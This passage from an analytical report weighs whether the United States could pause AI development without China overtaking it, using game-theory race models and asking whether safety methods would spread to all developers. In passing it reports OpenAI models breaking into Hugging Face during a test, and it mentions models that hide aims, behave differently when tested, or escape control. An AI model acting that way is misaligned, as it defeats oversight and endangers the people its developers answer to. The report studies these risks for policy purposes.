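The formula makes a pause look safer than it would be, because it has China slowing down as soon as American companies stop training. Chinese developers could keep distilling the best American models as long as customers could still use them, and they might draw level in about seven months, whatever *f* was, before slowing down. At half speed from then on, China would be two and a half months ahead after a year, instead of one month behind as in the table. The follower argument therefore gives more reason to think that China would struggle to pull far ahead than that it would struggle to catch up. Whether the copying could continue would depend on the terms of the pause. Lifland and colleagues' stopgap, for instance, would have companies devote all their compute to serving outside customers, which would leave the models available to copy.

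The seven-month figure is also backward-looking, since it measures how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. A country considering a pause needs to know how long China will take to reach today's American models, which can be longer. In July, scaling01 projected from their trends that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would match Mythos Preview 8.6 and 8.8 months after its release. The trend for China as a whole gave 11 months. These forecasts have wide margins and assume that China can keep following as it does now.

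The formula leaves out some things that would help China. *f* need not stay constant, because a government that saw an opening could start using stockpiled chips or concentrate many companies' chips in one project. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre will take 12. A rival that already had the chips could therefore expand considerably during even a short pause. A secret project would be worse, since the United States might not notice that China had caught up.

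Recursive self-improvement could change this calculation. If Chinese companies automated their own research during the pause, *f* could rise above one, and at twice today's speed China would catch up in three and a half months. So far, self-improvement seems to favour the leader. 祁 suspects it is an important reason American companies have widened their lead again, perhaps more important than chips or distillation. A follower can copy the answers of a released model, but it can't easily copy the work that an unreleased one does inside Anthropic or OpenAI. If this is right, a pause on automated research would give up the advantage that is widening the American lead, but it would also stop the activity that most worries supporters of a slowdown.

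### Could the United States slow down alone?

The newsletter mtslive argued in *America First* in summer 2026 that slowing American models might slow the whole world without a treaty. People who oppose slowing down often say that China would overtake the United States, but some of them also say that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If Chinese companies do progress that way, China is much less likely to take the lead.

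The author calls this speculation and admits that most of the evidence is "a few interesting tweets". The evidence doesn't include a measure of how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones. The argument also applies only to an American pause. American companies learn from Chinese research but don't depend on it, so a Chinese pause would do little to slow them.

Pacing makes the argument considerably stronger. Suppose American companies slowed to three-quarters of their present speed while China kept going at full speed. The seven-month lead would shrink by a quarter of a month every month, so it would last 28 months. American developers would make 21 months' progress in that time, so safety researchers would gain seven months, the same as from a seven-month halt. Against a rival at full speed, the leader can gain no more time than the length of its lead, whether it slows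 down or stops. But if China could manage only three-quarters of its speed on its own, the United States could keep to that pace indefinitely without being caught.

mtslive adds that companies could slow the release of new abilities without slowing their internal work as much, which would preserve the American lead. That would deprive followers of models to distil. But it would do little about loss of control, because the dangerous systems might be the ones still inside the companies. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, not after a release.

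Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known warning against this kind of partial restraint in 2023. He disclosed that he had a financial interest through his marriage to Anthropic's president. If everyone had shared his views, he would have supported a worldwide pause on large training runs and on work to improve chips and algorithms, but he feared that campaigners would get a weaker one. If only some countries paused, many researchers might move to the others. If governments banned large training runs but not work on algorithms and chips, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. And if the rules relied on trust, cautious people would obey them while the less cautious raced ahead.

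These two positions are closer than they look, because Karnofsky objected more to weak and temporary pauses than to unilateral ones. He thought an American law against training runs beyond the current frontier would probably be good, even without signs of progress on international enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously the US government took the danger. He held this view with very low confidence. He thought a pause would be harmful if it was imposed by an executive order that the next president would probably cancel, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms.

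Whether his worry about researchers moving abroad comes true may depend on access to chips. A researcher who left California could take know-how anywhere, but would find far less computing power in most other places. That deterrent depends on the US government controlling where the chips go. Chinese firms have reportedly rented capacity in foreign data centres, and American companies might be tempted to move their own training overseas. A unilateral pause that ignored data centres abroad would be leaky in the way Karnofsky feared.

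### What safety rules cost in the race

Many people use the China argument against ordinary safety rules as well as against a pause. Alexander estimates the cost of such rules, which in California and New York require large developers to publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities. He puts annual spending at about $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such testing, and supposes that OpenAI might have to spend $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the testing itself, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules.

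Under the rules, an American company that could otherwise train a model ten times larger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times larger. Alexander estimates that the tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one or two years. If every doubling of compute takes equally long, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

Chip sales matter far more. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress calculation that letting China buy advanced American chips could cut the advantage to about two to one, eliminating roughly 70 percent of the lead. He adds that safety rules could even help America in the race, because secure data centres are harder to steal from and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

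Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these points but rejects the conclusion. Its main objection is that rules slow an organisation by more than the share of money and staff spent on following them. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, but the essay argues that the department strains the business by far more than 2.5 percent. Compliance work might also put off some of the young researchers the companies most want to hire.

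The reply also questions whether China will remain content to follow. Alexander thinks Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and are concentrating on using AI in factories and weapons. But DeepSeek's founder does believe in it, and the Chinese government has a record of investing quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. The essay uses Claude to simulate 1,024 possible futures, varying factors such as the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. The exercise proves little, as the essay more or less admits, but it does show that a confident answer depends on many assumptions.

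The objection about friction is reasonable, and Alexander's 1 percent is little more than an informed guess. But friction would have to be severe for America to lose its lead. If safety rules slowed all work at American companies by 10 percent while China carried on at full speed, a seven-month lead would last almost six years. The objection is strongest if AI begins to improve itself recursively, because a small delay could then decide which country reaches AGI first.

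Neither side of this exchange shows what a pause would cost. Alexander's estimate of 1 or 2 percent covers testing and paperwork, so it doesn't apply to halting training for a year.

### How much of the objection survives

An American pause would not stop China, which has the people, many of the methods and enough chips to continue. But the United States could probably halt for a few months, or slow down moderately for a couple of years, and still be ahead, so the common claim that any American restraint would hand China the lead is wrong. A unilateral halt of a year or more would risk the lead, because nobody has measured well how much China's progress depends on following the United States. A halt lasting decades would almost certainly hand China the lead.

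Pausing now would also limit how long the United States could pause later without losing its lead. If it used six months of its seven-month lead now, it would have little left when its models became more dangerous and a pause might do more good. It could try to rebuild the lead by tightening chip controls and improving security against copying, but those measures could deepen Chinese suspicions and make a mutual pause harder to reach.

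## Whether rivals would gain by breaking a mutual pause

If the United States and China paused together, neither would fall behind while both kept the agreement, but each might still be tempted to win by building AGI in secret. Zhang and Du called the race a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it may instead be a stag hunt, in which neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other. Whether either side would gain by cheating depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, so safety research can change the incentive, sometimes by making cheating more attractive.

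### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. A promise to stay silent doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter does better by waiting for the stag if they expect the other to wait, and by chasing a rabbit if they don't. Both waiting and both chasing rabbits are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Both hunters prefer the stag, so each would chase a rabbit only if they doubted that the other would wait.

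In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) made an early case against treating AI as an ordinary arms race. She starts with a race in which weapons cost one unit and a country that arms alone takes ten units from its rival. Each country then does better by arming, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50 percent chance that any building destroys both countries, in which case each loses ten units. A country that builds alone now expects to lose one unit, and if both build, each expects to lose six. A country that holds back while its rival builds expects to lose ten. Each therefore does best by doing what the other does, as in a stag hunt. Grace made up the numbers, but the example shows that nobody can call AI an arms race without first estimating how dangerous it is.

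### How dangerous AGI must be for a pause to hold

The stag hunt essay replaces Grace's numbers with symbols. A country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains *W*, and the other country loses *W*. There is a probability *q* that the winner loses control, in which case each country loses *D* in the resulting catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither builds, nothing changes. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

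| This country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pause | 0 | −(1−*q*)*W* − *qD* |
| Build | (1−*q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

When both countries build, their even chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves only the risk of catastrophe. A country that expects its rival to build should build too, because the rival has already created the danger and staying out would only guarantee defeat.

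If the rival instead keeps its promise to pause, a country gains by building alone only if (1−*q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, or equivalently if *q* is less than *W*/(*W*+*D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below that threshold and a stag hunt when *q* is above it. In the stag hunt, a mutual pause is stable because a country would hurt itself by breaking it.

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent, which is close to Ash's claim that deterrence needs a chance of disaster well above 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay describes nine times as a fairly conservative assumption, because losing control could mean extinction.

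Ash also worried about how terrible it would be to lose. The size of that loss doesn't affect the threshold, because a country whose rival is keeping the pause isn't about to lose, but it does matter when a country doubts its rival. By the same formulas, pausing is the better bet only if the chance that the rival will pause too is at least (1−*q*)*W*/(*qD*). With *D* = 9*W* and a 20 percent risk of losing control, a country needs to be 44 percent confident that its rival will pause. At a 12 percent risk, it needs to be 81 percent confident. An agreement can therefore be stable in theory and still fail because the governments don't trust each other enough.

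### How safety progress could break a pause

The essay doesn't cover what happens to a pause when safety research partly succeeds. The following figures are this report's own calculation from the essay's formulas, with *D* = 9*W*.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Build while the rival pauses | Both build | Is a mutual pause stable? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20% | −1.0*W* | −1.8*W* | Yes |
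| 8% | +0.2*W* | −0.72*W* | No |
| 1% | +0.9*W* | −0.09*W* | No |

At a 20 percent risk, a country that broke the pause would expect to lose as much as the whole prize is worth, so both countries keep the pause. Suppose researchers then cut the risk to 8 percent. Breaking the pause now brings an expected gain of 0.2*W*, so both countries build AGI. Each then expects to lose 0.72*W*, whereas it would have lost nothing under the pause. The research has therefore left both countries worse off, even though it cut the risk by more than half.

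If the countries were going to race anyway, the same research would cut each one's expected loss from 1.8*W* to 0.72*W*. The research does harm on average only if a pause would have had more than a 60 percent chance of holding without it. Hardly anyone would put the chance of a lasting pause between the United States and China that high today, so this is a poor argument against safety research now, though it would be a much better argument for caution once a pause had begun.

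Much greater progress in safety research would avoid most of the harm. At a 1 percent risk, the pause still fails, but each country expects to lose only 0.09*W*. Governments could also maintain the pause by penalizing countries that break it. At an 8 percent risk, a penalty greater than 0.2*W* would remove the incentive to cheat, provided that the other countries could detect the cheating and impose the penalty.

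The example is pessimistic in treating AGI as a prize that one country takes from the other, because new medicines and faster growth might benefit both. If the winner gained *W* and the loser lost nothing, the threshold for a stable pause would still be 10 percent, but below about 5 percent both countries would expect to do better by racing than by pausing. Safety progress would then lead them into a bad race only if it stopped between those two figures.

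### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The essay's author noted in reply to a comment that the loser's AI might cause one too. If each country's AI had the same independent chance of escaping control, a second builder would add to the danger. With *D* = 9*W* and a risk from each system above about 11 percent, a country would then do better to pause even if its rival was building, so trust would hardly matter.

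The formulas may also make a pause look more stable than it is, because they assume the same *q* for a country that builds alone as for one that is racing. A country that broke a pause in secret would have no rival close behind, so it could be more careful. If the risk was 20 percent in a race but only 8 percent for a careful country building alone, a country would gain by breaking the pause, even though a race would be disastrous for both. A secret project might instead be more dangerous than an open one, since it would have fewer staff and no outside testers. Nobody has evidence on which is more likely, and the whole result could depend on it.

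The model also allows only two choices, building or stopping. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND think tank, instead compare a normal pace of development with an accelerated one. In their model, one country is certain to reach AGI at either pace, and if either country accelerates, the two share a cost. They also find a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and a stag hunt (which they call a coordination game) when it is high.

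The temptation to speed up is smaller in their version, because a country that keeps to the normal pace can still win. If it has a 25 percent chance against a rival that speeds up, the rival has raised its own chance only from 50 to 75 percent. Speeding up is worth a quarter of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If the shared harm from speeding up is larger than that, mutual restraint is stable. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to keep than an agreement to stop, at least if a country that cheats can gain only a modest lead.

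### More racers, and what they know about one another

More than two developers are racing, and they know something about one another's progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented the first formal model of the AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They give each team a random level of capability and let it choose how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. There is no disaster if the winner has taken full precautions, but the less careful it has been, the more likely a disaster becomes.

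The table applies their formulas to a case in which capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety's and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners on safety. This doesn't hold when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than taking risks does. In that case, with more teams, the winner is more likely to be a strong one that had no need to cut corners.

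More surprisingly, teams have more reason to give up precautions when they know where their rivals stand, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind does so to stay in front. Hostility also raises the risk. If the two teams in the last row minded each other's success half as much, the chance of disaster would fall from 42 to 23 percent.

This result is a better argument for limiting what inspectors report than for doing without the inspections that a pause would need. The teams in this model can neither agree to stop nor respond when another team speeds up. Inspectors could also check whether a country was training a forbidden model without telling its rival how good that country's researchers were.

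Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, they put more of the total into speed. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only while the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

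This is the bad outcome of a stag hunt on a larger scale. It could explain why company leaders warn about AI while building it, and why some of them ask for regulation. Giving developers more resources, such as compute, to improve safety always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms.

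The three economists find that a firm can sometimes make the whole race safer by credibly committing to slow down, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by a single company. He models three companies in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When one company slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

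If the three companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If they kept racing but each had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, up from 5 percent, the chance would fall only to about 54 percent. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then adjusted the strength of competition until the companies raced as fast as he had assumed. The precise percentages therefore mean little, but the comparison is a useful warning that extra safety spending may achieve much less if the race continues at full speed.

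### When one country is ahead

The stag hunt model's even odds don't fit a race that the United States is leading. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard using four variables: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. In their model, a state that pauses takes full precautions and may still win, but more slowly. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins.

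The paper describes four possible worlds. In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause because catastrophe would be too damaging. In *Preemption*, both race because each fears the other's advantage more than it fears catastrophe. *Trust* is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does but will race if it expects the other to race. In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it.

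Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of a safe victory, for evenly matched states to pause.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 times | 8.9 times |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Smaller winner's advantage, little uncertainty | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

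In the first row, states race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they pause only if they trust each other to do the same. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Uncertainty about superintelligence makes a pause easier, because neither state can be sure that racing would bring victory.

A large lead can make a mutual pause harder to maintain. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states chose the same policy. Suppose also that the winner takes the whole prize, there is little uncertainty, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then does best by pausing and the laggard by racing, because the leader is likely to win without taking risks and the laggard will probably lose unless it takes them. If this describes the United States and China, China would have more reason to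 break the agreement, and the United States might have to offer it something to stay.

The 15 percent risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers' opinions, so it is a rough guide at best. If the risk in the earlier worked example is lowered to 5 percent, the loss from catastrophe needed to keep a mutual pause stable between evenly matched states, shown in the first row, rises from 1.6 to 2.9 times the value of victory. Safer racing again makes cheating more attractive. But a state that raced with only a 5 percent risk would also be taking more precautions and would gain less speed, so the loss needed for a state to pause alone falls from 8.9 to 5.2 times the value of victory. Partial safety progress is therefore harmful in this model too, but less clearly so.

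### When rivals can respond to each other

In all the models of states so far, except the final form of the race, countries choose only once. Real countries can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms risk disaster only when the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

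When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. If the risk stays constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the boundaries between these cases are (1−*g*)(*α*−*β*) and (1−*g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

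When *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and the disaster rate is 0.3, the firms race if safety research moves at half their top speed, because the boundaries are then 0.5 and 1. If it moves at nine-tenths of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes stable instead of racing. Faster safety research helps the firms cooperate here, unlike in the worked example, where it had the opposite effect.

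The effect of safety progress depends on what the agreement allows. Under a complete halt, safety progress makes cheating safer and gives nothing to those who keep the agreement, so countries are more tempted to cheat as research succeeds. Under pacing, it lets everyone advance faster, so a firm gives up less by cooperating. This is a good reason to write an agreement whose limits rise as safety improves, rather than a fixed ban.

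Abraham and colleagues add that countries earn money from AI before anyone reaches AGI. If they earn more by developing AI cautiously, cooperation is easier while AGI seems distant, because they have more to lose by ending it. But today's companies compete for customers with each new model, and the faster ones may well earn more. Regulators would have to change that before this incentive could help sustain a pause.

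Firms are also more tempted to cheat if rivals are slow to notice. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of risk, firms can keep pacing only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Otherwise a firm can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, which supports the first of Amodei's three steps.

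*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. The threat of a shared catastrophe, however large, won't necessarily make rivals hold back. This result applies only under certain conditions, and the paper finds that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fear alone will produce a pause.

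### What leaders believe about the risk

A government acts on the risk it perceives. Suppose Washington thinks the chance of losing control is 20 percent and Beijing thinks it is 5 percent. If victory is worth *W* and catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, Beijing expects to gain 0.5*W* by building while Washington pauses. If Washington knows this, it should expect Beijing to build, and should then build too, even though it would have kept the pause if Beijing had shared its view. Convincing the less worried government of the risk would do more for an agreement than making the other government more worried.

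*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites company leaders' statements as a reason for hope. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, and Demis Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible". These figures only just reach the threshold when *D* = 9*W*, and company leaders don't decide whether a country keeps a treaty. Roussel and colleagues point to opinion polls, expert warnings and new government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control. Those signs are encouraging, but a government can fund a safety institute and still believe that its own engineers will keep AI under control.

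Leaders' personal interests may also differ from those of their countries. One commenter on the essay noted that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would greatly extend his or her life. Such a leader might accept a larger risk to win. A president facing an election in two years might care more about an economic boom than about a later catastrophe.

If leaders believed that building AGI would almost certainly destroy them, they would hardly need a treaty. Grace compares this to how the whole world avoids eating sand. She also points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they never explicitly agreed to hold back. Those technologies offered much less military power than AGI might, so they are only a partial precedent.

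Leaders with more moderate fears need to know that others will stop too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin*. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. People in a stag hunt would be expected to answer this way, though it is easy to promise restraint on a condition that nobody has met.

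In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did, but suspects that its rival may be one that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped usually helps, but up to a point it can make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out has a reason to let the rival go first. If both firms wait, neither stops. A mutual pause would therefore need an agreed time for both sides to stop and a way for each to check that the other has done so.

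## Whether a safety solution would reach every developer

Partial safety progress can tempt a country to break a pause, but a solution that every developer used would remove much of the reason for a pause. The case for safety research rests on the assumption that rivals would adopt a conclusive solution, because nobody wants a system they can't control. Adoption is likely if the method adds little expense or delay, or if it improves the product, but much less likely if it slows developers down. Even developers who adopt a safety method may respond by taking bigger risks.

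### Knowledge as a public good

A published safety method is what economists call a public good, because one developer can use it without leaving less for others, and its discoverer can hardly stop anyone from using it.

Whoever provides a public good gets only part of the benefit. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find this problem in a model of two developers. The race is more dangerous when safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, partly because each developer then relies on the other to be careful. They compare this to cutting carbon emissions rather than building a dyke. A safety method has to be discovered only once, but every developer has to apply it.

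After the discovery, four more things must be true before a method protects everyone:

1. Its discoverer publishes it or shares it with rivals.
2. It works on other developers' systems.
3. Its safety tax is small enough for them to accept.
4. They can tell that it works.

A company might keep a safety method secret because it gives the company an advantage, or because explaining it would reveal how its models work. Even a published method may need a lot of adaptation to work on a model with a different design.

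Open-weight models raise a further problem because users can run them without some of their safeguards. Software that checks a model's output for signs of misuse, for example, runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Safeguards that a developer trains into the weights come with the download, but users can sometimes remove them.

### Who would adopt a costly method

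In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this as a technique that makes a model both safer and more capable. A company that cared nothing about safety would still use it, because customers want a model that does what they ask.

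Suppose a method requires a developer to spend a month examining each new model for hidden aims, and to retrain the model if it finds any. Customers would notice only the delay. A company with a comfortable lead could accept the delay, and one whose leaders feared losing control of its models might accept it anyway. A company a few weeks behind its rivals would probably refuse unless the law required it.

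*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of catastrophe), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless laboratories to reject even convincing safety research. Cautious laboratories have the same incentives, but their leaders' values partly counteract them. If that is right, a costly safety method would slow down the developers who were already careful and help the others overtake them. An escaped system would harm reckless developers too, but they may not believe that theirs will escape.

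The safety tax also depends on whether customers can tell that a product is safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) notes that the tax may be small or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. But customers can't easily detect an AI system's hidden aims, and much of the harm would fall on other people, so regulators would have to require developers to guard against such aims.

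Extra safety work doesn't necessarily slow a developer's progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who shifts compute from serving a company's customers to safety and leaves its capability research alone. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If that chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These scenarios aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a safety rule could reduce risk without delaying new capabilities. Few companies would volunteer, though, because they would still lose sales.

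Governments could also develop AI themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a government-sponsored project could make the race safer if it put safety ahead of speed, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and give private competitors reason to be more cautious.

Safety methods that improve the product are the most likely to spread without government help, but they may also bring dangerous systems closer. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the allocation of compute before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capabilities. A sensible policy would therefore subsidise or require useful methods that don't improve the product. For those that do, it would apply the Carnegie Endowment's test before publication, weighing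 the safety gained against the capability added.

### What would count as conclusive

In its strongest sense, "conclusive" means mathematically proven, and a rival could check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Engineers have used formal verification for decades to prove that software meets a written specification. But in April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues judged the methods "severely underdeveloped" for machine learning, and inadequate for language models and for complex agents that interact with people. Even with better tools for finding proofs, somebody would still have to specify precisely what it means for an AI system not to work against its developers.

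A more realistic standard is that a method has worked in many tests, and that other developers can repeat those tests on their own models. Most engineering relies on this kind of evidence. It is less reassuring for AI because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and because a method that works on today's models may fail on much stronger ones.

A third possibility is expert agreement, which the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. Rival countries can produce shared scientific assessments, as the United States and China did when they joined 28 other countries in working on the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024. But agreeing on a summary of research is much easier than agreeing that a particular superintelligence is safe to build, and political pressure could distort either judgement.

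A developer in a hurry may accept much less than any of these. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) write in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the physicists remained worried until the first bomb test in 1945. They went ahead partly because the United States feared that Germany was building a bomb too. Emery and colleagues add that the project continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

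*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied this kind of pressure in an experiment with people. Unsafe choices earned participants more money immediately and moved them forward faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind drove people towards the unsafe choices. The setback hit only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment is limited evidence about a catastrophe that everyone would share. People might take more risks when others bear part of the harm, or fewer when the harm is so much greater.

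*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that if coming second seems infinitely bad, racers will rationally remove safeguards to go faster. As evidence that this is already happening, it cites safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other companies in 2024 and who said that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. The resignations are evidence of what those researchers believed, but not of how much more testing the companies would have done without competition.

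### How developers can trade safety for speed

Even if every developer adopted a good safety method, AI might not become much safer, because developers might respond by taking more risk. Drivers with seat belts, for example, may drive a little faster. This response, known as risk compensation, usually removes only part of the benefit. But developers in a race have another reason to take more risk, since it may help them win.

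Jensen and colleagues model this choice. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

- Performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*, where *X*ₚ is the compute spent on performance.
- The odds of avoiding disaster are *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* ÷ *p*^*θ*, where *X*ₛ is the compute spent on safety.

*A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of work is, and *α* and *β* measure how much extra compute helps. *θ* is the size of the safety tax, and when it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms every developer.

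Cheaper compute lets developers afford more work on both safety and performance, which can make disaster either less or more likely. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, so *α* and *β* are both 0.5. If a developer doubles its spending on both and *θ* is 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, they get 16 percent worse, because the gain in performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes identical developers safer overall only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*, though they checked this by solving many numerical cases and did not prove it in general. Their finding is a reason to be careful about subsidising compute without restricting its use.

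A better safety method raises *A* instead. The table applies their equations to two identical developers, each of which could cause a disaster. The parameters *α*, *β* and *θ* are all 0.5, and each developer's loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize.

| Situation | Share of compute spent on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the better method | 50% | 21% |
| Safety work twice as productive, same split of compute | 50% | 11% |
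| Safety work twice as productive, developers choose a new split | 36% | 14% |

The developers respond to the better safety method by moving compute from safety to performance. The chance of disaster still falls by a third, but the shift loses about a quarter of the possible reduction. A rule that kept half of their compute on safety would preserve the full reduction. These fractions depend on the numbers assumed.

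The loss can be larger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which everyone learns of a breakthrough that makes many AI systems safer at a fairly low cost. Within a few years, competition has made the systems that companies release as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

In that model, cheaper safety always lowers total risk if developers are already so close to the limit of performance that going further would be prohibitively expensive. They can't easily turn the improvement into speed. A very large improvement also lowers risk, because developers reach the limit and still have some safety left over. But if they have been holding back out of caution, a modest improvement may only encourage them to hold back less. Safety research would then help most with reckless developers if they adopted it, but they are the least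 likely to adopt a method that costs them much.

Stafford and colleagues reach a similar result for competing states. In their model, safety improvements can increase the total risk until a technology is fairly safe, after which further improvements reduce it. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner than friendlier ones, because a smaller improvement is enough to make them use the riskiest version. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, since in its model this requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. It seems more reasonable to expect safety improvements to lose some of their benefit than to increase the total risk.

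Faster safety research doesn't necessarily end a race, even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it favours pacing. If the danger rises in proportion to how far capabilities are ahead of safety, two firms may keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can advance capabilities.

Sharing research can also affect the race by revealing how capable each developer is. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge often made a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues show that the danger depends on how decisive a small lead is. If the slightest advantage guarantees victory, publishing capabilities tends to increase the danger. If luck also matters, publishing them is often safer, because developers who learn that they are far apart compete less. Closely matched developers, however, may compete harder. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology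 Races*, the published version of their paper, also describes both effects. Recursive self-improvement could make small leads more decisive, which would make openness riskier.

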